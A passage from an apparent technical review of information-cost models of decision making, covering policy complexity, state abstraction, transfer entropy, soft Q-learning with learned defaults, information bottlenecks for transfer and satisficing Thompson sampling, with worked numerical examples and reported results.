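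Going to a goal in stages sometimes has a much lower total cost than going there directly, which is impossible with an ordinary distance. At β = 0.01, an agent in a corner of the seven-by-seven grid has a cost of 73.9 to reach the square next to the corner. Its policy has to be nearly the same in every square, and the moves that work from most squares push it into the wall, so it makes the one move it needs with probability only 0.016. If it first goes to the square diagonally next to the corner, using a policy for that goal, and then switches to the policy for the original goal, the total cost is 10.9.

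The 85% saving comes from the defaults. Each policy has its own, and switching between them in effect gives the agent information about which way to move that isn't counted in the free energy. Archer and colleagues acknowledge this omission and plan to account for it. Until they do, the free energy between two places isn't a true distance, and dividing almost any trip into enough short legs could make its free energy look small.

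## Encoding the past: internal codes, memory and state abstraction

A policy maps states directly to actions, but most real agents choose using an intermediate summary of the state, such as a percept, a written note or a pattern of neural activity. This summary is the codeword, M. The agent encodes state s as codeword m with probability p(m|s), then decodes m into action a with probability π(a|m), without looking at the state again.

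### When a codeword is more than an action

Suppose the agent maximizes expected reward minus I(S;M)/β, with no penalty on decoding. It then gains nothing from a separate code. Processing a summary cannot add information about the state, so I(S;A) is never greater than I(S;M). The agent could therefore use the actions themselves as codewords, choosing each action in each state with the same probability as before. Its expected reward would stay the same, and the penalty would fall on I(S;A) instead of I(S;M). Walsh (2026), in *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, uses this step to turn the question of what a system should keep from its evidence into the single-decision problem.

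Penalizing the information used in decoding changes this. In the commuter's old town, it rains on half of all days, and she makes the wrong choice on one day in ten. If her codewords are the names of actions, encoding uses 0.53 bits. Each codeword then fixes the action, so decoding uses a full bit, for a total of 1.53 bits. If she instead makes about half of her mistakes when she reads the sky and the other half when she acts on her impression, each stage uses 0.70 bits, for a total of 1.40. Her codeword is then a noisy report of the weather that only partly determines what she does.

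An agent may also have too few codewords. With three codewords and six useful actions, it cannot give each action its own codeword, however small the penalty on information. It has to look at the state again or give up some of the actions.

The agent may also need the codeword later for another purpose. Suppose there are four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and the agent has to write a note about the current one before it learns its task. One possible task depends on whether the state is in the first pair or the second, and the other on whether its number is odd or even. Each task needs one bit, but the note has to contain two. Walsh therefore limits the reduction to a single decision. When a codeword also updates the agent's memory, a distinction that doesn't affect the present action can affect later ones, and he leaves that problem open.

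Walsh gives an example in which a code that seems sensible discards information the decision needs. A system is 90% confident in two situations, but in one of them its evidence comes from a fragile source. Acting is worth 0.50 with the sound source and −0.10 with the fragile one, while checking first is worth 0.35 in both. A system that stores only its level of confidence cannot tell the two situations apart. If they are equally common, it should always check, for an average of 0.35. One extra bit about the source would let it act when the source is sound and check when it is fragile, raising the average to 0.425.

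### Relevant information

Van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, use relevant information to measure how much an agent needs to know about the state to do a task well. It is the smallest I(S;A) among all policies that reach a given level of performance. For a single decision, this is the trade-off curve with bits as a function of utility, rather than the reverse.

Suppose four states are equally likely, and the right action is "left" in states 1 and 2 and "right" in states 3 and 4. Identifying the state takes two bits, but the relevant information for a perfect score is one bit, because the agent only has to know which pair it is in. Walsh gives the general rule that if each state has a single best action, the relevant information for a perfect score is the entropy of the best action.

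The minimum can be lower when some states have several best actions. Suppose both actions are equally good in state 2. The policy complexity is 1 bit if the agent always goes left there and 0.81 bits if it always goes right, but it falls to 0.69 bits if the agent goes left a third of the time. The agent then also goes left a third of the time on average across all states, so in state 2 it follows its default and uses no information.

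The information bottleneck gives the same answer to the original problem if the variable Y that the summary has to predict is the best action. States 1 and 2 predict the same Y, so they share a codeword, and the four states need two codewords, or one bit. The two approaches differ once the agent has to make mistakes, because the bottleneck measures how well a codeword predicts the best action, while relevant information measures the reward.

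The difference matters in *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, by Turner, Arumugam and colleagues, which compresses the states that an optimal agent visits. It defines the distortion between a state and a codeword as the KL divergence of the optimal policy in that state from the codeword's policy. This is the bottleneck's distortion, with the optimal agent's action as Y. An agent with no capacity then imitates the optimal agent's average behaviour. If the goal is above it 70% of the time and below it 30% of the time, it goes up with probability 0.7 and makes the right first move 58% of the time. An agent that maximised the chance of a right first move would always go up and be right 70% of the time.

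Turner and colleagues test their agents on a three-by-three grid. The agent starts in the centre, and a goal appears in one of two places. They define a task's complexity as the smallest number of bits that allows optimal behaviour. This complexity is highest when the two places are opposite corners. With goals at opposite edges, one bit is almost enough, but performance collapses below that. When capacity is short, the agent favours the closer goal. If the goals are equally easy to reach, it moves towards each with probability one half, which they call a coverall strategy. The imitation objective partly explains this strategy, because it heavily penalises ruling out any action that the optimal agent sometimes takes.

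They also prove that compression lowers the agent's value by at most √D / (√2 (1 − γ)²), where D is the average distortion in nats. This bound is loose. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy is worth more than 10, so the bound is informative only when D is below 0.02.

### Abstractions that appear as information gets dearer

In the four-state example, an agent with a perfect score treats states 1 and 2 as the same. When information processing is penalized more heavily, agents merge states even when this lowers their reward. Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, illustrate this with a shop that recommends a second product to each customer. For a laptop buyer, the best recommendation is a laptop sleeve, which earns a reward of 3. Recommending the best-selling computer product earns 2.2, and recommending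 the best-selling electrical product earns 1.6.

Their shop has thirteen products in four categories, which form two super-categories. If all purchases are equally likely and each has its own ideal recommendation, the options are:

| Recommendation | Bits | Utility | Gain per extra bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same best-seller for everyone | 0 | 0.86 | – |
| Best-seller of the super-category | 1.00 | 1.6 | 0.74 |
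| Best-seller of the category | 1.99 | 2.2 | 0.60 |
| Ideal product | 3.70 | 3 | 0.47 |

At β = 1.3, each bit of information carries a penalty of 0.53, so it is worth distinguishing the categories but not the products within them. Genewein and colleagues' solution at this β recommends the category's best-seller for all but three of the products.

As β increases, the entropy of the recommendations stays level, jumps, and stays level again. On each plateau, the shop draws on the same set of recommendations but matches them to customers more reliably as the limit on information processing loosens. At a jump, the set changes. The algorithm forms its groups entirely from the table of utilities, with no information about which products are similar, so it would group monitors with muffin cups if the same accessory suited both.

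### Perception with its own price

Genewein and colleagues next separate perceiving from acting, and give each a price. The agent maximises

E[U] − (1/β₁) I(S;M) − (1/β₂) I(M;A)

where the codeword M is now a percept. The solution has the exponential form at both stages:

π(a|m) ∝ p(a) exp{ β₂ Σ_s p(s|m) U(s,a) }

p(m|s) ∝ p(m) exp{ β₁ [ Σ_a π(a|m) U(s,a) − (1/β₂) D(π(·|m)‖p) ] }

where p(a) and p(m) are the agent's average use of each action and each percept. The first line is the ordinary limited policy for an agent that has only the percept. It uses Bayes' rule to work out which states the percept could stand for, and averages their utilities. In the second line, the bracket is the value of having percept m in state s, which is the reward it leads to minus the cost of decoding it. If two states give the same utility for every action, their brackets are equal, so the agent perceives them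 in the same way, however different they look. An engineer might design a sensor to report the state as accurately as possible, but this solution keeps only differences that are worth acting on.

In the simulated example, an animal meets others of nine sizes: three insects, three rodents and three big cats. It can ambush, sneak up, flee or use special hunting patterns that suit particular animals. Genewein and colleagues compare the optimal percept with a conventional sensor that reports the size with some random error and is tuned to transmit the same number of bits.

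When the penalty on information is small at both stages (β₁ = 8, β₂ = 10), both kinds of perception transmit about 2 bits. The optimal percept distinguishes individual insects and separates rodents from cats, but it does not distinguish among rodents or among cats, because the animal would treat members of each group alike. A perfect version of this code would take 2.1 bits if all sizes were equally likely, compared with 3.2 bits for the exact size. The conventional sensor uses some of its bits on the exact size of a cat and earns less.

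If acting on a percept is penalized more heavily (β₂ = 1), the animal no longer uses different hunting methods for insects and rodents, and its percepts reduce to two concepts, predator and prey. It earns about 3 units, as does an animal with a conventional sensor, but it uses fewer bits. If perception is penalized more heavily instead (β₁ = 1, β₂ = 10), the percept again mainly separates predators from the rest, but the animal now earns more than one with a conventional sensor that uses the same number of bits.

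The optimal percept does at least as well as the conventional sensor, because that sensor is one of the options considered in the optimization. The simulations show the form of the percepts, which depends on the utilities and on the penalty for information processing when choosing an action. Genewein and colleagues have no proof that their iteration finds the best solution, so these percepts might not be optimal.

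### Specialists

In their other design, the agent looks at the state twice. A general practitioner sends a patient to a specialist, and the specialist examines the patient again. The codeword is the referral, and it provides a default p(a|m) for the specialist, who pays only for departing from it:

E[U] − (1/β₁) I(S;M) − (1/β₃) I(S;A|M)

The two information terms add up to I(S;M,A), which is never less than I(S;A). If both terms are penalized equally per bit, the hierarchy therefore has no advantage over a single doctor who examines the patient once. If one stage has a lower penalty, the agent should process all the information there. Both stages are useful only if the first has the lower penalty but too few codewords to carry all the information, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge.

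Their example has six diseases, two types each of heart disease, lung disease A and lung disease B, and three possible referrals. When all six diseases are equally common, the first stage distinguishes heart disease, lung disease A and lung disease B. The lung specialists then apply a general treatment without further tests, and the heart specialist does all the testing allowed, because the general heart treatment works less well than the others. When heart disease is more common, the first stage instead identifies the type of heart disease and sends all lung patients to one specialist, who tests which of the two lung diseases they have.

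The hierarchy also gets around limits on hardware. Matching six diseases to six treatments takes 2.6 bits. Suppose the only low-priced components can carry 1.58 bits, enough to choose among three options. Two of them together can do the matching, though one cannot. In the example, using two cuts the price of a bit from 1/10 of a unit to about 1/15 with no loss of utility. With six referrals instead of three, the first stage would again do everything.

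### Looking ahead and remembering

Over a sequence of decisions, an agent can also reduce the information it needs by choosing which states to visit. Van Dijk and Polani give the example of a traveller taking a longer path with fewer difficult turnings. The usual calculation of relevant information does not capture this, because it gives all states equal weight. They therefore define look-ahead information, which adds up the information that the agent expects to use from a state onwards. It is like information-to-go without the environment's response. Their heuristic algorithm estimates future information use from the previous version of the policy.

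They measure the information used in a state as the drop in entropy, H(A) − H(A|s), rather than the divergence from the default. The two measures have the same average over states but can differ greatly for a single state. In the dry town at β = 3, the commuter carries her umbrella on 6% of all days and 55% of rainy ones. A rainy day uses 1.3 bits by divergence but −0.67 bits by entropy, which is negative because seeing rain makes her less sure of what she will do. A planner that adds up entropy drops from a particular starting point could therefore count indecision as reducing the information used.

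Memory can also save bits. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and leaves it in view for ten steps, and the agent earns one unit of reward at each step for naming the side that shows. A perfect agent's action reveals one bit about the state at every step, so a penalty on state-action information would apply to 10 bits in total. But the agent could look once, take in one bit, and then repeat its answer.

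Transfer entropy charges only for information that the agent's earlier actions do not already contain:

Σ_t I(S_t; A_t | A_{t−n}, …, A_{t−1})

where n is the number of past actions that the agent remembers. With n = 1, the first answer costs one bit. Each later answer costs nothing, because the previous answer already gives it away. The total is 1 bit.

The two ways of charging also lead to different behaviour when information is expensive:

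| Charge | Bits for ten correct answers | Correct at β = 0.5 | Bits used at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-action information at every step | 10 | 62% | 0.44 |
| New information only | 1 | 99% | 0.94 |

Under the second information penalty, a single bit yields ten rewards, so the agent observes the coin as carefully as if β were 5. This assumes that it can use its previous action without a penalty. A policy without memory has to observe the coin every time.

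*Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* shows that the best policy needs only the current state and the last n actions. The paper also gives the transfer-entropy penalty a physical meaning, as a lower bound on the total number of bits a sensor must send to a distant controller, provided n covers everything the controller remembers. For the coin, one message of one bit is enough. Whether a sensor and controller can always reach this bound was still an open question.

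### The forward-backward algorithm

The default is now the agent's average action given its recent actions, and it depends on which states the agent visits. This is the circularity that prevents ordinary backward planning. The algorithm in *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* deals with it by alternating between two passes. The paper works with costs and uses β for the price of information. With rewards and with β as the inverse temperature, the steps are:

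1. Start with any policy that gives every action some probability.
2. Go forward from the first step to the last. Work out how likely each state is together with each run of recent actions c, and average the policy over the states to get the default q_t(a|c).
3. Hold these defaults fixed and go backward from the last step to the first. Compute F_t(s,c) = (1/β) log Σ_a q_t(a|c) e^{βG}, where G is the reward for action a plus the expected value of F at the next step. The new policy is q_t(a|c) e^{βG} / e^{βF}.
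4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policy stops changing.

Each pass solves its half of the problem exactly, so the objective never gets worse. Updating the default with equal weights on all states lacks this guarantee. Computation grows linearly with the number of time steps, but each extra remembered action multiplies it by the number of available actions.

The algorithm converges to policies that satisfy the conditions for an optimum, but some of these aren't the best available. The paper gives a two-step example in which the initial state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent loses one unit whenever its action differs from the state, and its first action determines the next state. Each nat of information it uses adds one unit to its loss. An agent that always plays 0, or always plays 1, uses no information and loses half a unit on average. An agent that treats 0 and 1 symmetrically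 loses 0.76, including the information penalty, but the algorithm stays at this policy if it starts there.

In the navigation example, Alice walks through a maze without a map. Bob has the map and sends her one of five instructions at each step, but he is penalized for finding out where she is. She moves as instructed about 80% of the time. Each step before the goal adds a penalty of one unit, and missing the deadline adds 10,000. One route is short and has several dead ends, and the other is long and simple.

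With a deadline of 55 steps and an information penalty of 10 per nat, Bob sends Alice along the long route, where he needs only a rough idea of her position. With a penalty of 1, he uses more information and sends her along the short route. Cutting the deadline to 45 steps also changes the solution at the higher penalty. If Bob can take his previous instruction into account, he chooses the short route even at a penalty of 10. A model that penalizes information separately at each step would therefore predict the wrong route for a Bob who remembers.

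### A budget as a sensor

Tishby and Polani point out that a finite information budget gives the agent only a partial view of the state, much like a sensor, even when the state is fully observed. In models with codewords, the encoder p(m|s) acts as this sensor. The simulated animal's "predator or prey" percept results from the optimisation.

Limiting how many bits an agent can use per step is different from giving it a poor sensor. Suppose a dial points to one of four numbers and stays there for ten steps, and the agent earns one unit at each step for naming the number. If a fixed sensor reports only whether the number is in the lower or upper pair, the agent must guess within the pair and is right half the time, for an average of 5 units. An agent that sees the whole dial but can use only one bit per step, with no memory, can be right 81% of the time and earn 8.1. If it also remembers its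 previous answer, it can be right 81% of the time at the first step and always after that, for 9.8, because its first answer contains one of the two bits it needs and its second look supplies the other.

The 81% depends on measuring the budget as mutual information. An agent limited to one yes/no answer per step would be right half the time at the first step. With memory, it would still be right from the second step on, because it could ask a different question. Under a budget, the agent can observe at the next step what it left out at this one, which it could not do with a fixed sensor.

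### Compressing states and actions together

Planning can take a lot of computation even for an agent that sees everything, so researchers also use compression to make the planning problem smaller. Larsson and colleagues add coarse states to a four-by-four grid, each standing for a block of four squares, and give the agent extra actions that switch between the fine and coarse views. The agent's policy then also determines how much detail it considers, but the designer still decides which squares form a block.

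Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, lets the optimisation form the groups, and compresses actions as well as states. Someone learning to walk has to advance the free leg, which is sometimes the left and sometimes the right. Merging states alone cannot represent this, because the same useful action has a different label in each state. Rosas therefore compares pairs of states and actions. Two pairs are close if they give similar rewards and lead to similar next states. The method minimises

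I(S̄;S) + λ I(Ā;S,A | S̄) + β × (average distance)

where S̄ and Ā are the abstract state and action, and λ sets the price of action information relative to state information.

The new element is a rule for how detailed the abstraction should be at each stage of learning. Rosas proves that the error in the agent's estimate of the best attainable value is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

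The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error comes from the simplification itself. The agent starts with a coarse abstraction and raises β to refine it once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, because further practice at the same level of detail would then bring little improvement.

Rosas tested the method on three small standard tasks: finding a way through four rooms, driving a taxi, and fetching a key to open a door. The table gives the effective share of state-action pairs that the abstraction kept when the agent first performed optimally, and compares it with merging only the pairs that are exactly equivalent:

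| Task | Pairs | Kept by exact merging | Kept by the adaptive method | States kept | Actions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 1,664 | 95% | 32% | 37% | 86% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 33% | 16% | 67% | 24% |
| Door and key | 1,165 | 20% | 13% | 37% | 36% |

In the four-rooms task, most of the reduction in information comes from states. In the taxi task, most of it comes from actions, because picking up and dropping off passengers matter only in a few places. In another test, the agent keeps a ring of two to seven computers running by rebooting one at a time. As the ring grows, the agent needs a smaller share of the state-action information to reach 99% of the best performance. The abstract states mostly reflect local patterns of failure and the number of computers that are down.

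Rosas considers only fully observed problems small enough to list every state. The method penalises detail in the planning problem, not the link between state and action. In the four rooms, 32% of 1,664 pairs is about 530, or 9 bits, far more than the policy needs to pick an action. The theorem's bound uses the worst abstraction error in any state, but the algorithm minimises an average, so a rare state could have a much larger error than the rule assumes.

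### Memory judged by the decisions it supports

An AI agent in a long conversation has to decide what to remember from it. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* measures a memory by the decision quality it loses. Its agent sees the current question and one of K memory slots, but not the conversation itself. The setting is therefore no longer fully observed: the agent in the coin example could always look again, whereas this one loses whatever its slots leave out. The budget is also a number of slots rather than an average number of bits.

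Several histories can share a slot if some single action is good enough after all of them. Checking the histories in pairs is not enough. Suppose one action works only after histories 1 and 2, another only after 2 and 3, and a third only after 1 and 3. Any two of the histories can share a slot, but all three cannot. The paper proves that deciding whether K slots are enough for a given tolerance is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case.

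The paper's algorithm, DeMem, therefore learns a grouping step by step. It keeps the grouping fixed for a period and records how well different actions work. If it finds from these records that two histories in the same slot can't share a nearly optimal action, it marks them as incompatible and regroups the histories into K slots. With 100 contexts, four actions, a resolution of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the proof of its performance requires trying each action in each context more than 20,000 times. Real users rarely ask the same question twice, so the version for language models instead checks whether candidate answers conflict.

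The main test was LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini wrote the answers, and the same two models judged them. In this data, the similarity of two passages is only weakly related to whether they can share a slot (rank correlation 0.10). With the same budget at answer time, retrieval by similarity found 66% of the needed evidence and DeMem found 83%. DeMem scored 91.1% overall with GPT-4o-mini and 92.0% with GPT-4.1-mini. The best rival memory system, Mnemis, scored 88.8% and 90.6%, but these gaps are smaller than the variation between runs, about four points.

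In the same test, models that had the entire conversation in view scored only 68.1% and 76.3%, so having all the information available did not mean they could use it.

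## Learning algorithms with an information cost

Planning with the Bellman equation requires the rewards and the transition probabilities. An agent that has to learn them observes only individual steps, each consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. It sees one next state where a planner would average over all of them, and its early estimates of action values are mostly wrong. An information penalty helps with these errors, and researchers who build learning agents have mostly used it for that reason, without assuming that the agent's information processing is limited.

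### Soft Q-learning

Q-learning, a standard method, stores an estimate Q(s,a) for every state and action. After each step it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Soft Q-learning, which Roy Fox, Ari Pakman and Naftali Tishby described in 2016, replaces the maximum with the value of a limited decision:

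Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + (γ/β) log Σ_a′ ρ(a′) e^{βQ(s′,a′)} − Q(s,a) ]

Here α is a learning rate and ρ is the default policy, which is uniform in the usual version. The formula is the planning recursion for a fixed default policy, with one observed next state in place of the average over next states. This substitution is correct on average because the recursion takes that average outside the logarithm. Tishby and Polani's information-to-go is harder to learn this way because it contains log P(s′|s,a), which the agent would have to estimate.

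The maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is 1 three times out of four, so Q-learning gives the state an average value of 0.5. Soft Q-learning with a uniform default and β = 1 gives it 0.22. If the estimates are accurate, however, the soft value is too low. With actions worth 1 and 0, it is 0.62, although the agent could get 1 by choosing the better action.

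The learner should therefore start with a small β and raise it as its estimates improve. Fox and colleagues raise β in proportion to the number of updates, so their agent ends up doing ordinary Q-learning. A real limit on processing would remain after practice, so the penalty here is a regulariser, a deliberate bias that keeps the learner from relying on its estimates too early.

### Learning the default as well

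A uniform default is a poor choice when some actions are rarely useful. For example, an agent that can move in four directions along a single row of 20 squares, with the goal at the right-hand end, can get there from the left-hand end in 19 steps by always moving right. This policy has no information cost if the default is the agent's own average behaviour, but with a uniform default it has an information cost of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, per step. When β is close to zero, that cost outweighs the benefit of a shorter path, and the agent wanders at random, taking 760 steps on average.

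Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx (2019), in *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization*, let the agent learn its default while it learns the values. Each step goes as follows:

1. In state s, the agent usually takes the action with the highest ρ(a)e^{βQ(s,a)}. With a small probability it explores, and then it draws the action from ρ, where Q-learning would pick one uniformly.
2. It moves the default a little towards its current policy: ρ(a) ← (1 − α_ρ) ρ(a) + α_ρ π(a|s).
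3. It makes the soft Q-learning update with the new default.
4. It raises β.

If the policy stopped changing, the running average in step 2 would converge to the agent's average behaviour over the states it visits, and the algorithm would penalize mutual information. The algorithm is an approximation because the policy keeps changing in practice, and because the agent weights states by how often it visits them, whereas the discounted objective gives more weight to early states.

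In a three-by-twenty corridor, this agent learned to go right faster than Q-learning or soft Q-learning. In an eight-by-eight grid where the agent had to move left exactly once, all methods performed about equally well. Grau-Moya and colleagues then trained neural-network versions on 19 Atari games for 50 million steps each, with β tied to the inverse of the current prediction error. They scaled the scores so that 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. The agent's median score was about 30% higher than that of soft Q-learning and 50% higher than that of a deep Q-network, the version with no penalty. The agent matched the deep Q-network's final score after a fifth as many steps.

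The gain varied between games. Based on each method's best saved agent, the learned default came first in 11 games, soft Q-learning in five and the unpenalised network in three. In *Up'n Down* the learned default scored 394% against 231% for soft Q-learning, but in *Alien* it scored 40% against 102% for the unpenalised network.

The learned default affects both exploration and the value update. To separate the two effects, Grau-Moya and colleagues gave soft Q-learning the full method's exploration rule but kept its uniform default in the value update. On a subset of eight games, this improved soft Q-learning slightly, but not to the level of the full method. Most of the benefit therefore comes from better value estimates, which suggests that the penalty acts more as a regulariser than as an aid to exploration.

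A learned default can also hinder exploration. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that if an action is useful in one state and heavily punished in all others, the default may give it almost zero probability, so the agent never discovers where it is useful. Unlike the commuter in the dry town, who knew what her umbrella was worth when she stopped considering it, a learner may drop an action because of a mistaken estimate and then never collect the evidence that would correct it. Mixing in some uniform exploration would reduce this risk.

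### The regularised Bellman operator

*Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, by Felix Leibfried and Jordi Grau-Moya, asks what can be proved about the value update when the default is adaptive. A Bellman operator takes one guess at the value of every state and returns a better one. With a price on mutual information it is

(BV)(s) = max_π E_π [ R(s,a) − (1/β) log (π(a|s)/ρ(a)) + γ E V(s′) ], subject to ρ(a) = Σ_s p(s) π(a|s)

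The weights p(s) are fixed in advance and don't depend on which states the agent visits. If ρ is also fixed, this is the soft Q-learning operator, and if ρ is uniform, the information cost is equivalent to an entropy bonus.

Because the default depends on the policy in every state, there is no closed formula for a single application. Leibfried and Grau-Moya prove that the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm computes it, with V fixed and R + γ E V(s′) as the utility of a single decision. For N actions and a uniform starting policy, the gap to the optimum after M rounds, averaged over states, is at most

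log N / (Mβ)

With five actions and β = 1, the gap is guaranteed to be below 0.016 after a hundred rounds. A smaller β penalizes information more heavily and weakens the guarantee. At β = 0.01, the gap is only guaranteed to be below 1.6 after a hundred rounds.

The theorem covers only one application of the operator, but learning a value function takes many. The convergence argument for a fixed default doesn't apply to a shared one, because it requires that raising V never lowers the result in any state. Raising the value of going left in one state makes left more likely under the shared default, which can lower the result in another state where the agent should go right. Leibfried and Grau-Moya don't prove that the whole procedure converges.

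In experiments, the algorithm did converge on a sixteen-by-sixteen grid. The agent gets 9 for reaching the goal in the bottom left corner and −1 for every other step. It has five actions, including staying put, and γ = 0.9. At small β, the adaptive default gives higher values than the uniform one, as it did in the corridor. As β grows, both sets of values approach those of the unlimited agent, and the choice of default stops making a difference.

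### Continuous actions

A simulated robot chooses how hard to turn each joint, so it has no list of actions to sum over. Leibfried and Grau-Moya's algorithm for this case, MIRACLE, is an actor-critic method: one neural network (the actor) chooses actions, and others (the critics) estimate how good they are. The actor maximises

Q(s,a) − (1/β) log [ π(a|s)/ρ(a) ]

and a further network learns ρ by fitting the distribution of actions in a memory of recent steps. Fixed state weights would make no sense here, because many combinations of joint angles are physically impossible. The agent therefore weights states by how often they occur in its memory.

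Leibfried and Grau-Moya compared MIRACLE with soft actor-critic, a leading method at the time, which in effect has a fixed uniform default. They ran both methods on each of eight robot tasks with ten random seeds, using the same β of 10 and the same code except for the default. MIRACLE was consistently better on the simpler robots. On the complex ones it was sometimes much better, most clearly on the four-legged Ant robot, and sometimes no better. By the best score reached so far in training, it was clearly ahead on five of the eight tasks. One of its ten Ant runs collapsed late in training.

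Leibfried and Grau-Moya attribute the mixed results to the penalty pulling the policy towards its past actions, which may differ from those that further learning would find. Their derivation treats control as statistical inference, with ρ as a prior over actions that they adjust to fit the data better, and they don't present β as a property of the robot. They judge the penalty by whether it raises the reward, and a fixed limit on bits could never raise the reward of an agent that already knew what to do.

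### Bottlenecks and new tasks

Compression might also help an agent apply what it has learned to new tasks. *InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) was an early and influential attempt at this. Its agent receives a goal G, such as the direction of a target, at the start of each episode, and maximises reward minus (1/β) I(A;G|S). (The paper's β is the penalty weight, written 1/β here.) The agent can use the state without penalty, but is penalised for letting its goal influence its action. The default policy is π₀(a|s), the agent's behaviour in state s averaged over goals.

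A neural network encodes the state and goal as a codeword Z, and the agent chooses its action from the state and Z. Computing I(A;G|S) exactly is infeasible at this scale, so Goyal and colleagues penalise a computable upper bound, the divergence of the distribution of Z from a standard normal distribution. In training, the agent develops habits that serve many goals and departs from them only in states where the goal matters, which Goyal and colleagues call decision states. In a T-shaped maze with a possible goal at each end of the crossbar, only the junction is a decision state.

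They trained agents to find an object among small rooms and tested them in larger ones:

| Agent | Success, medium rooms | Success, large rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard actor-critic | 56% | 36% |
| Same network as InfoBot, no penalty | 44% | 24% |
| InfoBot | 81% | 61% |

The middle row shows that the improvement comes from the penalty, not the extra network. But these agents see only a small patch of their surroundings, and the penalty in part encouraged a good way of coping with that. In a related task the agent learned to follow walls, which works in a maze of any size. The results provide little evidence about an agent that sees the whole state. In one fully observed maze, Goyal and colleagues treated the output of a planning module as the "goal" to see where the agent would consult it. They report that the agent did so only near junctions and other decision points.

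They then froze the trained encoder and gave a new agent a bonus for visiting states where the old one had used a lot of goal information. The bonus shrinks with repeated visits. With five rooms in a row, the new agent succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 54% for an agent rewarded for curiosity and 0% for one rewarded only for visiting rare states. With three rooms, the other two agents did slightly better, at 95% to the new agent's 90%. The divergence was a penalty when the old agent was trained but is a reward at this stage, so here it guides exploration and cannot represent a scarce resource.

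*Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tests transfer to new layouts. In each experiment, the agent learned in three random mazes and then moved to a fourth. With an information penalty of 0.05 per nat (β = 20), it reached a near-optimal reward about twice as fast as an agent without a bottleneck. With a penalty of 0.0001, it did about as well as the agent without a bottleneck. This difference is consistent with compression causing the gain.

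*A Theoretical Analysis of Information Bottlenecks for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Clauw, Polani and Catenacci Volpi, 2025) explains why compression can help agents that learn on several tasks and then face new ones without further training. Its main result bounds the generalisation error by the excess information in the codeword, meaning whatever the codeword retains about the observation that doesn't help to predict the policy. For example, if each training maze has walls of a different colour, a codeword that records the colour lets the agent memorise a route for each maze, and those routes are useless in a maze of a new colour. The agent can't memorise mazes by colour if the codeword keeps only the position of the openings.

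They also propose two measures of whether transfer is likely to work. One needs no trained encoder and compares the tasks' action distributions, rewards and dynamics. The other, latent-action divergence, compares action distributions after encoding to check whether the abstraction has kept the behaviour that should transfer.

A bound of this kind does not guarantee good performance, since an agent that ignores its observations has no excess information and may do badly on every task. The training tasks also determine which information counts as excess, so if a new task depends on the colour of the walls and the training tasks did not, the bottleneck will have removed information the agent needs. Compression helps to the extent that old and new tasks require the same distinctions, which the two measures are meant to detect. The bottleneck serves as a regulariser in this theory, so an agent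 with unlimited capacity would have the same reason to use one.

### Bits that the agent still has to learn

Dilip Arumugam and Benjamin Van Roy use rate-distortion theory to limit the bits an agent must learn about its environment, rather than the complexity of its policy. Suppose a prize is in the same one of a thousand boxes every day. An agent that always opens that box has zero policy complexity, but it first needed about 10 bits of information to find the box. The commuter who knows that umbrellas keep off rain has nothing left to learn, yet she uses up to a bit of information about the weather every day.

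The agent holds beliefs about its unknown environment E and updates them by Bayes' rule. Most learning algorithms aim for the optimal action. Arumugam and Van Roy let the agent aim for an easier learning target, an action Ã drawn with probability δ(a|e) when the environment is e. The information needed to learn the target is I(E;Ã). This excludes any randomness in the target that would remain even if the agent knew the environment, because there is nothing to learn about it.

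*Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Arumugam, Kumar and colleagues, uses online shopping as an example. A search may return thousands of offers, and finding the best means checking them all. If each of a thousand shops is equally likely to be the cheapest, identifying the cheapest takes about 10 bits of information. If 100 of them are within a few pence of the cheapest, finding one of those 100 takes only about 3.3 bits. An agent with this easier target stops exploring once it finds a good shop, while an agent that aims for the cheapest continues.

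The best target solves

maximise E[U(E,Ã)] − (1/β) I(E;Ã)

This problem has the same form as the single-decision problem, with the unknown environment in place of the state and the agent's beliefs in place of the state frequencies, so the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm also solves it.

### Thompson sampling with a price on information

Choosing a target doesn't yet tell the agent how to explore. Thompson sampling does this for the optimal action: the agent draws one possible environment from its beliefs and takes the action that would be best there. It therefore tries each action as often as it believes that action to be optimal, and stops trying those it has ruled out. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, review a version that aims for a cheaper target:

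1. Draw many possible environments e₁, e₂, … from the current beliefs.
2. Run the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm on this sample, starting from equal probabilities, to get the target δ(a|e) for each environment.
3. Pick one of the sampled environments at random and draw an action from its δ.
4. Observe the result and update the beliefs.

When information is free, step 2 converges to the best action in each environment, and the procedure is ordinary Thompson sampling.

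They simulated a choice among three slot machines. The agent believes that the machines pay −1, 0 and 1 on average, each with a standard deviation of 1. When the penalty on information is below 0.1 per nat, the agent behaves like a Thompson sampler. As the penalty rises from 0.1 to 10, it drops the worst machine, then the middle one, until it always plays the one with the highest expected payoff. They report that above 10 its choices move towards playing all three equally often.

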